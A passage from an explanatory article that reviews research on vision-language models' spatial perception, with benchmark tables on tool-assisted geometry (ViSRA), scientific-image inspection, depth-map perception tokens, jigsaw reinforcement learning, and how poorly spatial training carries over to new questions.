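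Mou and colleagues got better results by having tools do the geometry as well. In their system, ViSRA, specialist models find and track the objects and reconstruct the room in three dimensions, and simple functions then calculate distances and directions. ViSRA raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on VSI-Bench from 37.6% to 52.2%, and its score on relative direction from 39.6% to 71.7%.

On about 80 counting questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 36.9% when answering directly and 55.0% with ViSRA. The score rose to 80.6% when people drew the boxes around the objects by hand in place of the detector, which suggests that most of the errors with ViSRA came from the detector.

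### More inspection of scientific images

A model that can use tools to enlarge or measure an image still has to perceive what the image shows. *VIALS-AA* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, tests this with 161 tasks on scientific images. Models could run code and inspect the images as often as they wanted. The company ran each task three times and counted it as solved only if all three answers were right.

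Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how more image inspection would affect either one's score.

Inspection can fail, as in one task where the model has to estimate the weight of the protein in the spot labelled 22 in an image of a gel. Proteins settle at different heights in the gel according to their weight.

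| Model | Turns | What it did | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | Enlarged the image once and looked | 40–50 kDa (right) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | Measured the scale and calculated the weight | 40–50 kDa (right) |
| Grok 4.7 | 27 | Looked at 20 views with grids, thresholds and reference lines | 50–70 kDa (wrong) |

Grok 4.7 seems to have measured the position of the printed "22" and its arrow instead of the faint spot they point to. Claude measured the label at about 53 kilodaltons (a unit of weight for proteins) and the spot at about 48.7. Grok's reference lines didn't help because it measured the wrong thing.

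### Training a model to draw depth maps

Training can improve a model's own perception, so that it answers without a tool. Bigverdi and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model, to write out a depth map as part of its reasoning. They compressed Depth Anything's maps into grids of ten by ten cells, with one of 128 codes in each cell, and added these codes, called perception tokens, to the model's vocabulary. When asked which point is nearest, the trained model writes the points' coordinates, then the 100 codes for the depth map, and then its answer.

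| Model | Two points (BLINK) | Three points | Four points | Five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 54.0% | 35.5% | 37.9% | 29.0% |
| Trained on questions and answers only | 68.5% | 58.9% | 52.4% | 41.1% |
| Trained with perception tokens | 64.5% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 54.8% |
| Program reading the trained model's maps | 91.9% | 78.2% | 71.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with Depth Anything's maps | 70.2% | 57.2% | 44.3% | 26.6% |

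The model trained with perception tokens did better than the version with ordinary training on HardBLINK, but not on BLINK's original two-point questions. The comparison also favours the perception-token model, because it trained on 20,000 depth maps on top of the 500 photos with questions that both versions used.

In the fourth row, the trained model draws fairly good depth maps from the photo alone, but a program that reads those maps does much better than the model. With two points, the program gets 91.9% right and the model gets 64.5%. Training therefore taught the model to recover depth but not to use its own maps well. GPT-4 Turbo also used Depth Anything's maps poorly. With five points, it scored only slightly above the 20% expected from guessing.

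Little of the improvement carried over to CV-Bench's depth questions, which ask about boxed objects instead of marked points. LLaVA scored 62.2% before training, 60.0% after ordinary training and 64.8% after training with perception tokens. With about 600 questions, differences of this size could be due to chance.

### Training on puzzles and depth order

In *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on puzzles that need no human labels. In this method, the model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In one version of the puzzle, the model put nine shuffled pieces of a photo back in order. In another, it sorted six marked points in a photo of a room from nearest to farthest. A depth sensor supplied the correct order.

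Sorting points helped a great deal on two tests and only slightly on the others:

| Test | Before | After training on depth order | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA-2K (which of two points is nearer) | 54.45% | 71.56% | 17.1 |
| SAT-Real | 48.66% | 64.00% | 15.3 |
| OmniSpatial | 42.66% | 45.99% | 3.3 |
| VSI-Bench | 37.74% | 40.64% | 2.9 |
| SPARBench | 35.75% | 38.31% | 2.6 |
| ViewSpatial | 36.52% | 38.62% | 2.1 |
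| All-Angles | 47.56% | 49.06% | 1.5 |
| 3DSRBench | 57.42% | 58.13% | 0.7 |

The DA-2K task is nearly the same as the training task. The SAT-Real scores are consistent with a test of 150 questions, in which case the gain would be 23 more correct answers. On the other six tests, which cover layout, viewpoint and movement, the gains are between 0.7 and 3.3 points.

Even the large gain on depth may come partly from a shortcut. Wu and colleagues chose points at least 40 pixels apart in the picture and at least 20 centimetres apart in depth, but they didn't balance how high the points were in the picture. In a photo of a room, a model could earn much of the reward by sorting the points from bottom to top. A test with misleading cues, like those of Zou and Marttinen, would show how much the model relies on this shortcut.

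The photo puzzles produced smaller but broader gains, from 1.1 to 6.1 points on 13 tests. The gain on DA-2K was 5.9 points, although the puzzles contain no mention of depth. Four-piece puzzles helped less than nine-piece puzzles. Ordinary training on the right answers also helped less than reinforcement learning, and it lowered scores on two tests.

A model can also master a puzzle without learning much that applies to slightly different ones. In *Jigsaw-R1*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on photos cut into two pieces, then tested them on photos cut in other ways. The model had to say how two of the pieces were placed in the original photo. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering without written reasoning.

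| Puzzle | Guessing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces | 50% | 50.4% | 98.9% |
| Three pieces in a line | 50% | 49.6% | 65.9% |
| Four pieces in a line | 50% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Two by two pieces | 12.5% | 13.2% | 14.9% |

Wang and colleagues say that the models generalise to more complex puzzles, but only the result for three pieces supports this, and only weakly. In two-thirds of those questions, the two pieces are neighbours, as in training, so a model that had learned to place neighbours and guessed the rest would score about 83%. With four pieces in a line, half of the pairs are neighbours, and the same model would score 75%, whereas the reported score is 53.9%.

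A shortcut could explain this. With two pieces, the model sees a picture that is either intact or has its halves swapped, so it only has to judge whether the picture looks right. That judgement doesn't help with three or more shuffled pieces.

The effect on other visual tasks varied by model. Across four tests of counting, spatial relations and visual detail, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average barely changed, from 79.98% to 80.10%. The average of the much smaller InternVL2.5-2B rose by 9.9 points, but most of the gain came from one counting test.

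### New questions about the same videos

Mou and colleagues tested how far spatial training carries over to new questions. They wrote about 1,600 questions of three new types for the videos in VSI-Bench. The first type asks which object is farthest from another, whereas the original asks which is nearest. The second reverses a direction question, and the third asks whether something blocks the view between two objects. The table pairs each spatially trained model with an older or plainer model of similar size.

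| Model | VSI-Bench | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.5% | 33.5% |
| Spatial-MLLM-4B, with spatial training | 47.9% | 27.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.2% | 36.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, with spatial training | 48.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with spatial training | 62.1% | 37.7% |

The three models with spatial training beat the models they are paired with by 13 to 25 points on the original benchmark. On the new questions, one led by 5 points and the other two did worse than their counterparts. The paired models differ in more than spatial training, so the table doesn't isolate its effect. But both sets of questions use the same videos, so unfamiliar scenes can't explain the drop.

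Spatial-MLLM scored 40.7% on the original distance questions but 14.2% on the "farthest" questions, about half of what the untrained models got. A model that had learned to pick the nearest object, whatever the wording, would produce this pattern.

The image networks that Linsley and colleagues trained to judge lines of sight also did much worse once the test changed.

ViSRA did better than the trained models on the new questions, scoring up to 28.9 points higher than the models it ran on. The comparison slightly favors ViSRA because its toolkit includes a function that calculates whether one object blocks the view of another, which is the subject of one of the new question types.
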